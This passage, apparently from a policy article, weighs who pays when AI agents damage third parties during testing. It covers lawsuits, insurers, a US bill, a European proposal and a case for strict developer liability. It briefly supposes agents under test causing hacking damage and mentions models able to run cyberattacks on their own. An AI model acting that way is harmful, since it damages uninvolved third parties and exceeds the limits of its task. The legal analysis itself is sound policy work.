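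In the United States, the owner could sue for negligence and might have a claim under computer intrusion law. Eastland reports that legal experts are unsure whether current law is strong enough. The Hawley–Murphy bill aims to settle that question for hacking incidents. In Europe, the Green politician Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that covers testing and development. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for models that can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

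For now the victim's own cyber insurer would probably pay first, up to the policy limit, and might then try to recover the money from the developer. A victim without cyber insurance would bear the cost while the case went through court.

Testing is the clearest case for strict liability on the developer alone. The developer chooses the task, sets the safeguards and decides when to stop, and no deployer or customer shares control. It can also record every hour an agent runs, which gives insurers the exposure data they lack for most AI use. If tests caused $5 million of damage to third parties once every 100,000 hours, the expected cost would be $50 an hour, and the developer could compare that with the cost of isolating its tests better.

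Strict liability could also discourage developers from running tests that would reveal a danger before release. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by applying the same rule after release, so developers could not escape liability by testing less.
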